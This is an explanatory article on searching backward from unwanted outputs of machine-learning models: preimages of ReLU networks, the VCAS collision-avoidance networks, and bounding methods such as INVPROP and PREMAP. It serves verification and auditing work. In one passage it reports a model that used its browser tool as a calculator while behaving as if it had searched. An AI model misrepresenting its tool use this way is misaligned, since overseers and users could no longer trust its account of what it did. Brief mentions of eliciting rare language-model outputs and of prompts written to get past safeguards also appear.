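# Searching backward from an unwanted output to the inputs that produce it

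## What does it mean to search backward from an output?

Searching backward from an output is a way of auditing a machine-learning model. The auditor names an output that the model should never give, then looks for the inputs that produce it. In ordinary testing, the tester picks inputs, runs the model on them and inspects the outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, similarly divide methods for certifying neural networks into forward analysis, which starts from the inputs, and backward analysis, which starts from the outputs. For language models, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call running a prompt to get a reply the "forward problem" and finding a prompt for a given reply the "backward problem". They consider the forward problem inherently simpler. Auditors take on the harder problem mainly because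 severe failures tend to be rare.

### Rare failures and random tests

Forward testing works well for frequent failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a candidate model write the next reply to each, and counted the misbehaviour in the replies. Across 60 pairings of a model release with a category of misbehaviour, the predicted rates closely matched the rates after release (correlation 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). They also note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

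Deployed models face far more inputs than any test set holds. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployment involves billions a day. At that scale, passing every test is weak evidence that a model won't fail in deployment. If a million randomly drawn tests all pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A service that answers a billion queries a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily.

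Estimating the rate is hard for the same reason. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an output's probability is well below 1/n, n sampled inputs will almost never produce it, so the sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They care about such small probabilities because rare inputs can become more common after release, including when people deliberately write prompts to get past a model's safeguards.

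Random testing can take a long time to find rare failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested the controller of a simulated lunar lander by adding noise to its sensor readings, and counted a landing outside the pad as a failure. They needed two billion runs and 520 days of sampling to estimate the failure probability at 5.6 in 10 million, an average of one failure for every 11 hours of simulation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) likewise describe direct sampling as highly inefficient for the rare failures of language models.

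A tester may also have no idea where to look. In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) trained a small network to approximate the parabola x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20. They then asked which inputs make the network output a value between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data. On the true parabola, those inputs lie in narrow bands around −45 and 45. For the network, they lie between −80.88 and −77.35 and between 68.46 and 71.48. A tester who trusted the formula would have tried inputs near −45 and 45 and missed both intervals. Forets and Schilling found them by working back from the output.

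### Preimages and failure regions

The output set contains the outputs the auditor is asking about, such as every number from 6 upward or every reply that contains a certain sentence. The input domain contains the inputs the auditor searches. The preimage is the set of all inputs in the domain that the model maps into the output set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) writes the preimage as {x ∈ X | f(x) ∈ Y} for a network f, an input domain X and an output set Y.

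The preimage of an unwanted output may consist of several connected parts, each called a failure region, a term from software testing. According to *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020), many studies have independently found that the inputs on which a faulty program fails tend to cluster, more often in blocks or strips than as isolated points.

Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A network of this kind consists of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and replaces every negative result with zero. The function that does the replacing, max(0, x), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the last layer usually leaves it out. A very small example is enough to show most of what matters here:

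f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1)

This network has one input, two ReLU units and one output. At x = 8 the units give 7 and 0, so the output is 7. At x = −3 they give 0 and 2, so the output is 2. Between −1 and 1 both units give 0, so the graph is flat there, and it rises in a straight line on either side. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear like this, although a network of practical size has many inputs and far more pieces.

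Let the input domain run from −10 to 10, and suppose that any output of 6 or more is unwanted. On the right side of the valley, f(x) = x − 1, which reaches 6 at x = 7. On the left side, f(x) = −x − 1, which reaches 6 at x = −7. The preimage therefore consists of two failure regions, −10 to −7 and 7 to 10. For a larger network, the same calculation requires an algorithm that works backward through the layers one at a time.

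A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, define the completion of a prompt by taking the most probable next token, appending it and repeating. Under that rule the model is a fixed function from prompts to outputs, and the preimage of an output is the set of all prompts that lead to it. The set of possible prompts is enormous, and because prompts are discrete, there is no slope for a search to follow. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ different prompts of ten tokens.

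Chatbots often draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and an unwanted reply the next. For this case, Jones and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a reply sampled for it shows the behaviour in question. An auditor can then count a prompt as part of the preimage if its elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

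Failing prompts can fall into groups that work in the same way, even though text has no obvious notion of a connected region. In a harmless example from the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, the target output is the phrase "over the lazy dog". One kind of prompt asks the model to repeat the phrase, and another gives the first half of the familiar sentence about the fox and lets the model finish it.

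### Five tasks that start from an output

"Finding the failures" can mean several different things, and a method that does one of them well may be no use for another.

The least demanding task is to find one failing input. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this falsification. A gradient search can do this on the example network. It starts at some input, measures the slope of f, takes a step in the direction in which f rises, and repeats. At x = 5 the slope is 1, so the search moves right until it passes 7, where it finds a failure and stops. It never tries negative inputs, and its result doesn't show that there is a second failing region. If the search starts at x = 0, it does not move, because the slope there is zero.

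Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe both problems in simulated vehicles and other control systems. Falsification tends to find only one failure, and a pass-or-fail signal is the same for every safe input, so a gradient method has no slope to follow. They replace the signal with a smooth score based on the distance to failure, and run several samplers from different starting points. Both remedies would help here, but the second would help only if at least one sampler started on each side of the valley.

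Describing all the failing inputs is a much larger task than finding one. In the example, the description is the pair of intervals, which an engineer could use to build a guard that blocks every input of size 7 or more. A single failing input at 7.2 would not show where the guard should begin. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives such guards as one reason to list failing inputs, and retraining the network on those inputs as another. But according to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody expects a generally efficient method.

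Sometimes the auditor only needs to know how much of the domain the failures fill. In the example they fill 6 units out of 20, a violation rate of 30%. Marzari and colleagues argue for this number because a standard verification tool returns only a yes or a no, so it gives the same result for a network that fails on a thousandth of the domain as for one that fails on half. The violation rate can rank the two networks, but it depends heavily on where the auditor sets the boundary of the domain. Over inputs from −100 to 100 the example network has a violation rate of 93%, and over inputs from −5 to 5 the rate is zero. The rate is even harder to interpret for text, because most random sequences of ten tokens are gibberish that no user would type.

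The violation rate does not measure how often failures occur in use. If the inputs in use follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the boundary at 7 lies 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, and failures occur about 0.05% of the time. The violation rate is more than 600 times higher. Marzari and colleagues offer it as an estimate of the probability of error, but this is correct only if all inputs in the domain are equally likely. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) calls the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile, and recommends looking for failures where that distribution is dense.

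An auditor who follows this advice wants to sample failing inputs in proportion to how often they occur in use. In the example, the auditor would draw from the normal distribution and keep only the draws that land in the preimage. Positive and negative inputs would come up equally often. About 86% of the sample would have an absolute value between 7 and 8, a band that makes up only a third of the preimage, so repairs should probably begin there. Corso and colleagues distinguish two related aims: finding the single most likely failure, which in the example is a tie between 7 and −7, and estimating the total probability of failure, which is 0.05%. For prompts, sampling in proportion to use is an application of Bayes' rule.

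Finally, the auditor may want to prove that no input fails. Suppose the unwanted outputs are those of 10 or more. The two units of the example network can never both be positive, since one needs x above 1 and the other needs x below −1, and neither can exceed 9 within the domain. So no input from −10 to 10 can give an output of 10 or more. Forets and Schilling similarly proved that their parabola network never outputs zero or less by computing the preimage of those outputs and finding it empty.

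A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. With the original threshold of 6, a thousand inputs drawn at random from the normal distribution have a 63% chance of missing both failure regions, and the gradient search from x = 0 always misses them.

### Somebody has to name the output

All five tasks take the output set as given, and a person has to supply it in a form that a program can check. Corso and colleagues make defining the safety property the first step of validation. One of their examples is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Behaviour in text is harder to specify. In the paper on investigator agents, Li and colleagues specify the output either as an exact string or as a description in ordinary language, and a second model judges whether a reply fits the description. In their 2023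 paper, Jones and colleagues score pairs of prompt and output, for instance giving a high score to a French prompt that the model continues in English. They acknowledge that writing a score faithful to the behaviour can be difficult.

An error at this stage affects every later step. If harm in the example begins at an output of 5, even a flawless search for outputs of 6 or more misses all the inputs between 6 and 7 in size. Under the normal distribution, harmful inputs occur about 0.27% of the time, and more than four-fifths of them are in that missed range.

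Searching backward can't find failures that nobody has thought of, but forward testing can. Williams and colleagues report a behaviour that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. Nobody could have searched backward for this before thinking of it, but an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release.

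*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases. Its procedure runs a system on inputs drawn from expected use and maintains an upper limit on the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can check the limit after every run and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee. The procedure still needs a rule for recognising failures, and it limits the probability of new kinds of failure without identifying them. Once a forward test has exposed a new failure, the auditor can name it and search backward for other inputs that cause it.

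The methods depend on the kind of model and the task. For ReLU networks, some algorithms compute the preimage exactly. Others bound it, as in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), or count failing inputs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) lists regions with guaranteed coverage of the preimage and a limited share of points outside it. Model inversion, used in *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026), constructs an input, typically an image, that gives a prescribed output. For language models, gradient-guided search changes a prompt token by token until the output appears, while sampling methods draw many different prompts for the same output. Other methods estimate the probability of a rare output, sometimes without any failing input to start from.

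## How is the exact set of inputs computed for a ReLU network?

For a ReLU network, an auditor can compute the whole preimage by undoing the layers one at a time, starting with the last. The output set must be described by a list of linear inequalities. "The output is 6 or more" is a single inequality. "The network picks class 3" takes one inequality for each other class, requiring the class 3 output to be at least as large as that class's output. The region defined by such a list is a polyhedron, which is also called a polytope if it is bounded.

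The method relies on two elementary facts given by Kwiatkowska and Zhang. To find the preimage under a whole network, one can take the preimage under each layer in reverse order. If a set consists of several pieces, its preimage is the union of their preimages, so the algorithm can compute each piece's preimage separately.

### One layer at a time

Each layer has a linear part, y = Wx + b, followed by the ReLUs. Going backward through the linear part is easy. Let the permitted values of y be those with Cy ≤ d, where each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of d form one inequality. Substituting Wx + b for y gives C(Wx + b) ≤ d, which rearranges to

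CWx ≤ d − Cb

For an affine map y = Wx + b, the inputs whose outputs fall in a given polyhedron form another polyhedron, called the preimage, described by the same number of inequalities. The calculation doesn't invert W, so it works even when many different inputs give the same y. In an example from Forets and Schilling, a layer computes −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2, and the permitted outputs run from 2 to 3. The preimage is the set of points where −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ lies between 0 and 1. This set is an infinitely long band in the plane, because x₁ and x₂ can increase together without changing the output.

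The ReLUs take more work. A neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise, so a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The layer is linear under any one pattern, so the algorithm handles each pattern separately. It puts zero in place of every neuron that is off and adds the sign conditions that define the pattern. It then uses linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints, to check whether any point satisfies all the inequalities. The preimage is the union of the nonempty sets that these inequalities define.

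Forets and Schilling send their band back through a layer of two ReLUs, which gives four cases:

- If both neurons are on, the piece is the part of the band where both coordinates are positive.
- If only the second is on, x₂ must lie between 0 and 3.125, while x₁ can be any negative number or zero.
- If only the first is on, −0.46x₁ would have to lie between 0 and 1, which is impossible for a positive x₁. The piece is empty.
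- If both are off, the layer gives (0, 0). This point lies in the band, so the entire quadrant where neither coordinate is positive belongs to the preimage.

Preimages are often unbounded, as the quadrant is, because a ReLU maps every negative number to zero. It turns both −1 and −1,000,000 into zero, so if zero is permitted, every negative number is too. Even the preimage of a single output point is in general a union of unbounded polyhedra. The leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant, avoids this because no two inputs give the same output. The preimage of a bounded set then stays bounded, provided that the linear parts are also one-to-one. In an audit, the input domain is usually bounded, and intersecting each piece with it leaves only polytopes, which are bounded.

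### The two-region network

The example network, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1), is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs to its two ReLUs are s₁ = x − 1 and s₂ = −x − 1. An output is unwanted if it is 6 or more, so the outputs of the two ReLUs must add up to at least 6.

| Neurons on | Conditions on s₁ and s₂ | Conditions on x | Piece of the preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | s₁ ≤ 0, s₂ ≤ 0, 0 ≥ 6 | Contradictory | None |
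| First only | s₁ ≥ 6, s₂ ≤ 0 | x ≥ 7 | 7 and above |
| Second only | s₁ ≤ 0, s₂ ≥ 6 | x ≤ −7 | −7 and below |
| Both | s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 0, s₁ + s₂ ≥ 6 | x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1 | None |

Intersecting the two remaining pieces with the domain from −10 to 10 gives the failure regions, −10 to −7 and 7 to 10. Unlike a gradient search, the algorithm needs no starting point, so it can't get stuck on one side of the valley. It also shows that these are the only failure regions.

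The other two patterns contribute no inputs to the set, for different reasons. Both neurons are off when x lies between −1 and 1, but the output there is 0. No input turns both neurons on, but the algorithm can't detect this when it inverts the ReLUs, because s₁ = s₂ = 3 satisfies every condition in the last row. The contradiction appears only after the step back to x. In a deep network, the algorithm may carry pieces like this through several layers before it finds that no input reaches them.

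The exact set of inputs is a union of polyhedra for any ReLU network. Fixing whether each neuron is active or inactive makes the whole network a single linear function on one polyhedron of inputs, according to a theorem in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025). Within that polyhedron, the conditions on the output become linear conditions on the input.

### A network trained on a parabola

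Forets and Schilling give a more realistic example, a network with one input and two hidden layers of three ReLUs, trained to approximate a parabola from 100 points between −20 and 20. The network outputs 100 to 105 for inputs near −79 and 70, whereas the true parabola takes those values near ±45.

The weights, printed to two decimal places, explain the gap. Above about x = 13.2, no neuron changes state, and the network computes roughly 1.65x − 13.6. Below about x = −10.7, it computes roughly −1.41x − 9.6. These lines fit the parabola quite well up to the edge of the training data. At x = 20, the network gives about 19.4, and the correct value is 20. Beyond that, the parabola keeps getting steeper while the network's slope stays constant. At x = 45, the parabola is above 100, but the network gives only about 61.

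Every ReLU network behaves like this far from its training data. Along any straight line through the input space, the network has finitely many linear pieces, so the last piece in each direction continues forever with the same slope. That slope depends on how the network fitted the data nearby. Here the two slopes differ, so the preimage is not symmetric, although the parabola is. Forets and Schilling conclude that the network generalises poorly, but note that the preimage still has one negative and one positive interval.

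The choice of domain matters a great deal for an audit. If the auditor had restricted the domain to the training range of −20 to 20, the preimage of 100 to 105 would have been empty. The proof would have been correct for that range but would not have covered a sensor reading of 70.

The weights also show why the network never outputs zero or less, as proved earlier. The final layer multiplies its three ReLU outputs by 1.92, 1.01 and 0.83 and adds 0.33. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the network's output is at least 0.33. The algorithm therefore finds a contradiction in all eight patterns of the last ReLU layer and can stop there.

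A preimage is exact only for the weights used to compute it. Repeating the calculation with the rounded weights shifts the right-hand interval by 0.3, to about 68.8–71.8. Engineers often round a network's weights to save memory, and an auditor would then have to recompute the preimage for the rounded network.

### From rule extraction to aircraft

The idea goes back to the 1990s, when researchers wanted to turn trained networks into readable if-then rules. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, treated rule extraction as an inversion problem and solved it by sending unions of polyhedra backward through the layers. Networks then mostly used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, which Maire approximated with straight segments. The extracted rules could therefore match the network as closely as desired, but not exactly. Melnik and Pollack (1999) published an algorithm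 that lists the polytopes of inputs leading to each output, for networks whose neurons jump between two values. Their demonstrations include a vowel recogniser and a predictor of the stock market's direction.

According to Forets and Schilling, Maire's work never became well known, perhaps because piecewise linear activation functions were not yet in use. Maire's method also relied on assumptions that rule out the ReLU, a small gap that Forets and Schilling closed in 2023. By then others had worked out the method for ReLU networks. Matoba and Fleuret (2020) derived the formulas for linear and ReLU layers in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, without citing Maire. Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) gave a version for leaky ReLUs that solves the equations by elimination, in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

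Collision avoidance suits the method because the networks are small, their inputs have a physical meaning and a wrong output can be fatal. The original systems look up their advice in a very large table, which is hard to store on certified aircraft hardware. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built an open-source system called VerticalCAS (VCAS) and replaced its 1.22-gigabyte table with nine networks that take up 103 kilobytes. The networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time.

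VCAS chooses among nine advisories, including "clear of conflict", "do not climb" and several strengths of climb and descent. It has a separate network for each possible previous advisory. Each network scores every advisory, and VCAS selects the one with the highest score. To find the inputs for which a network outputs a climb advisory, an auditor can compute the preimage of each climb advisory and take their union. The auditor could then search this set for encounters with another aircraft just overhead.

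Julian and Kochenderfer checked safety by working forward in time. They divided the possible encounters into small cells, worked out which advisories could occur in each, and tracked the aircraft under worst-case assumptions. A cell on the border between two advisories has to count as both, so the analysis includes some movements that can never happen. Matoba and Fleuret measured how common such cells are in a related system that gives turning advice. With 40 divisions along each of three dimensions, 5.1% of the cells had corners with different advisories. With 200 divisions (eight million cells), the figure was 1.0%. They warn that an overestimate of 1% at one step can grow considerably over later steps.

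Exact preimages remove this source of error because they locate the border itself. Matoba and Fleuret demonstrated this on a network of 16 neurons that was about 96% accurate. They fixed the angle between the aircraft and plotted the exact region for each of five turning advisories. A plot made by testing points on a grid looks similar but can miss details smaller than the grid spacing. Matoba and Fleuret noticed such details in a plot by Julian and Kochenderfer, which had islands of "strong right" inside a region of "weak right". A pilot crossing such an island would receive a stronger warning just as the danger was receding.

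### How the pieces multiply

The amount of computation can grow quickly with the size of the network. A layer of n ReLUs can split a piece into 2ⁿ pieces, and the layer before it can split each of those again. Forets and Schilling give a limit on the order of 2^(kn) pieces for k layers of n neurons. The networks that Julian and Kochenderfer trained for VCAS have five hidden layers of 25 neurons, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

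*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* reports results for Matoba and Fleuret's method on much smaller VCAS networks, with a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. The method computed the set of inputs for which "clear of conflict" has the highest score. On average, this preimage consisted of 131 polytopes and took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters) to compute. Approximate methods covered about 90% of the same set in seconds. The paper leaves the exact method out of its comparison on larger networks that balance a pole or land a simulated spacecraft, because the method cannot handle networks of that size.

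A layer of 21 neurons has 2,097,152 patterns, so the run took about 3 milliseconds per pattern, as expected for a program that tests every pattern in turn. At the same speed, a layer of 30 neurons would take 38 days, and a layer of 40 would take more than a century.

Almost all of those tests find nothing. Forets and Schilling noticed the same in networks with many neurons per layer, where most of the sets turned out to be empty. The reason is geometric. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, and a limited number of flat boundaries can cut a space into only so many parts. In the two-region network, the boundaries are the points −1 and 1. Two points cut a line into three parts, so one of the four patterns has to be impossible. In a space with m dimensions, n boundaries make at most

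C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

parts, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of n. With 21 neurons and the four inputs that describe a VCAS encounter, the limit is 7,547. At least 99.6% of the patterns therefore correspond to no input at all. In the parabola network, with its single input, only seven of the 64 patterns occur.

A better program can avoid most of the wasted tests. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes a search that sets neurons as active or inactive one at a time, using linear programming at each step to check whether any input still fits. If none does, the search skips every pattern that begins the same way. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) also searches the patterns as a tree. For a layer of 21 neurons with four inputs, such a search needs at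 most about 56,000 checks instead of two million. The 6,352 seconds therefore partly reflect one implementation, and a careful program could probably do the same job in minutes.

Another approach is to walk from one linear piece to the next. The algorithm in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) starts in one piece on the boundary of a safe region and steps across shared faces to neighbouring pieces that the boundary also crosses. It never visits an empty pattern, but the proof that it finds every piece assumes that the boundary is connected. In the two-region network, the boundary of the unwanted set is two separate points, −7 and 7. A walk that starts at 7 would never reach −7 and would miss half the failures.

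None of these improvements removes the exponential growth. The geometric limit helps only when a network has few inputs. Once it has at least as many inputs as neurons in the first layer, the formula gives the full 2ⁿ patterns. An image classifier with 784 pixels and 100 neurons in its first layer can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns in that layer alone. Later layers add more pieces, and the exact problem remains #P-hard.

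Matoba and Fleuret point out that ordinary yes-or-no verification has the same exponential worst case. They conjecture that finding a preimage takes roughly as much computation as one verification. The forward method they compare against needs a verification for each advisory in every cell the aircraft can reach, so finding the preimage could still take less computation overall. But the conjecture concerns worst cases, and a verifier can stop at the first failing input it finds, while an algorithm that lists the whole preimage must continue.

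A preimage can have more pieces than separate regions. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, in which the preimage splits into four pieces and then sixteen. The output condition reduces to 3z₃ + z₄ ≥ 0, where z₃ and z₄ are ReLU outputs and so never negative. The condition therefore always holds, and the sixteen pieces together cover the whole square of inputs under study. Likewise, many of the 131 polytopes for VCAS may touch, so they may form fewer than 131 separate regions. To count failure regions, an auditor has to work out which pieces are connected.

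### Which networks the method covers

The method works for any network built from linear layers and functions made of straight pieces. According to Matoba and Fleuret, that includes a good part of the standard image classifier:

- Convolution and average pooling are linear.
- Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, is a combination of linear steps and ReLUs. For two numbers, max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).
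- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has no effect on the finished network. Batch normalisation becomes part of the weights.
- A residual block, which adds a layer's input to its output, is still linear under each on/off pattern, and they give a formula for its preimage.

In practice the size of such classifiers is a much greater obstacle than their design.

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. If the auditor asks only which class scores highest, they can drop the softmax, because it never changes the order of the scores. Questions about the probabilities are harder. With two classes, "the probability is at least 90%" means that one score exceeds the other by at least 2.2, which is a linear condition. With three or more classes, the condition involves a sum of exponentials, and the region has a curved border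 that no finite list of linear inequalities describes.

The exact set may also be computable when the network's final activation function is smooth. Nancy and colleagues allow any invertible function there, since the auditor can apply its inverse to the target value before starting. If the hidden layers use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, the exact set can't be expressed as polyhedra. Maire replaced the curve with straight segments, and Forets and Schilling propagated ranges of values backward and forward through a small sigmoid network, but both methods give approximations.

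Attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens, is another obstacle. It multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another, then applies a softmax. The method fails even without the softmax, because multiplication can produce curved borders. For example, the border of the region x₁x₂ ≥ 1 is a hyperbola, which stays curved however finely the plane is divided.

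## How is the set bounded when it is too complex to compute?

An auditor who can't compute a preimage exactly can enclose it in a simpler set or fill part of it with simpler sets. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so no input outside it produces the unwanted output. An under-approximation lies wholly inside the preimage, so every input in it produces the unwanted output. Inputs in the over-approximation but outside the under-approximation may or may not produce that output.

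In the two-region network, the failing inputs run from −10 to −7 and from 7 to 10. The intervals from −10 to −6 and from 6 to 10 are an over-approximation with 1.33 times the volume of the preimage. Blocking them stops every failure but also blocks some harmless inputs, such as 6.5. The interval from 8 to 10 is an under-approximation that covers one third of the preimage. It contains plenty of failing inputs for retraining, but a guard built from it would let other failing inputs through, such as 7.5.

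Some papers take the wanted output as the output set, for example the correct label of an image. This swaps the two readings:

| Output set | Inside an under-approximation | Outside an over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outputs | Every input fails | Every input is safe |
| Wanted outputs | Every input is safe | Every input fails |

### Two straight lines for each undecided neuron

The main methods for computing such bounds rely on linear relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. The algorithm first works out the lowest and highest values, l and u, that the number s entering each neuron can take within the domain. If u is zero or less, the neuron is always off and outputs 0. If l is zero or more, it is always on and outputs s. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, and its output satisfies

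αs ≤ max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The algorithm substitutes these lines for the neurons, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line of each neuron that adds to the output and the lower line of each neuron that subtracts from it. The network's output then lies between two linear functions of the input.

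In the two-region network, the numbers entering each neuron range from −11 to 9, so the upper line for each is 0.45s + 4.95. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves f(x) ≤ 9. The network's true maximum is 9, but the bound is the same for every x, so it can't rule out any input and the over-approximation is the whole domain.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is f(x) ≥ x − 1, which proves that every input from 7 to 10 fails. Swapping the slopes proves the same for every input from −10 to −7. With a slope of 1 for both, the bound is f(x) ≥ −2, which does not prove that any input fails. No choice of slopes covers both regions, because a single linear condition selects only one side of the domain.

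If the output set has several conditions, each gives a linear bound, and together the bounds define a polytope. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, trained a network to recognise which of four parking lots a vehicle is in. The lots are the quadrants of a square with sides of length 2, and lot 1 covers the points where both coordinates are between 0 and 1. Along the left edge, where x₁ = 0, the initial over-approximation of the lot 1 preimage extends up to x₂ = 1.18, while the initial under-approximation stops at 0.63 or lower. The approximations must be refined to determine whether the points between those heights belong to the preimage.

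### INVPROP: enclosing the preimage from outside

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, by Kotha, Brix and colleagues, introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that computes over-approximations of the preimage. The auditor chooses a direction c, and the algorithm searches for the smallest value of c·x among the inputs whose outputs lie in the output set. If that value is m, no input with c·x below m can produce an output in the set. Each direction gives one flat boundary, and the boundaries together enclose the preimage. Two directions for each input dimension are enough to form a box.

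Finding m exactly requires solving an integer program with an on/off variable for each undecided neuron, which can take exponential time. INVPROP therefore lets the output of each undecided neuron take any value in a triangle, below the upper line and above both 0 and s. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The relaxation only adds possibilities, so it can lower the minimum but not raise it. The resulting boundary may be too far out, but it can't cut off a failing input.

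Even linear programs are too slow if the algorithm has to solve one for every neuron, so INVPROP bounds each program through its dual. The dual drops the condition on the output and instead adds a penalty for breaking it. Take the right half of the two-region network's domain, from 0 to 10, and look for the smallest x with an output of at least 6. The second neuron is off there, and the upper line of the first gives f(x) ≤ 0.9x. For any penalty rate γ of zero or more, the smallest value of

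x + γ(6 − 0.9x)

for x between 0 and 10 is a lower bound on the failing inputs. This is because 6 − 0.9x is zero or negative for every failing input, so the added term can only reduce the total. A rate of 0 gives the bound 0, a rate of 1 gives 6, and a rate of 10/9 gives 6.67, the best available. A rate of 2 gives only 4. All of these bounds are valid, so the algorithm can improve γ by gradient steps and stop at any point. The calculation needs no linear-programming solver and runs well on graphics processors.

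INVPROP then uses the new bound to tighten the others. If x is at least 6.67, the number entering the first neuron is at least 5.67, so that neuron must be on. The algorithm can replace its upper line with the exact function x − 1, and a second round gives x ≥ 7, the true edge of the failure region. In a deep network, the condition on the output narrows the ranges of neurons in every layer, and each narrower range can help narrow others. Ordinary verifiers compute the ranges for a layer only from the layers before it. In one control test, repeated tightening reduced the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude. However, the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

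A single enclosure of this kind is always convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. With failures at both ends of the domain, it has to include everything in between, which is why the example started from one half. Kotha and colleagues show the same problem in a classifier with an extra output for unfamiliar inputs, where the inputs it treats as familiar form a non-convex set. They enclosed this set in three ways:

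| Method | Volume relative to the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integer programs, undivided domain | 1.47 | 1,562 seconds |
| INVPROP, undivided domain | 4.39 | 3.8 seconds |
| INVPROP, domain divided into four | 1.14 | 12 seconds |

The excess in the first row comes from using a convex shape with a limited number of flat sides. The rest of the excess in the second row comes from the relaxation. Dividing the domain reduces both.

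The largest network in the INVPROP tests is an object detector with 167,000 neurons. The task was to prove that small changes to a given image cannot alter the result. The researchers combined INVPROP with α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, and used INVPROP only for the last two intermediate layers. Of 464 cases, α,β-CROWN alone verified 348 almost immediately. Of the other 116, it verified 48 within five minutes each, and the combination verified six more, leaving 62 undecided.

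Verifying such a case is much easier than describing a full preimage. The domain is a small neighbourhood of one image, so the neurons have narrower ranges and fewer of them are undecided. The verifier also only has to show that the preimage of the wrong answers is empty there, rather than describe a shape in 8,112 dimensions. Kotha and colleagues expect their full method to work best with boxes when there are many inputs, and to struggle with rounder shapes.

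### PREMAP: splitting where the bound is worst

PREMAP can compute both kinds of bound, and it divides the domain as it goes. Its first version appeared in Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole domain. Adjust the slopes α by gradient steps to make an under-approximation as large as possible, or an over-approximation as small as possible.
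2. Estimate from sampled points how far the approximation in each part of the domain differs in volume from the preimage there. Pick the part with the largest difference.
3. Split that part in two, either at the midpoint of one input's range or according to whether one neuron is on or off.
4. Compute new bounds for both halves, and return to step 2 until the approximation reaches a target or the time runs out.

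The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes, and it is valid whenever the algorithm stops. In the two-region network, one split at x = 0 lets the lower bounds recover both failure regions exactly. The over-approximation shrinks from the whole domain to the intervals [−10, −6.67] and [6.67, 10], which together have 1.11 times the true volume.

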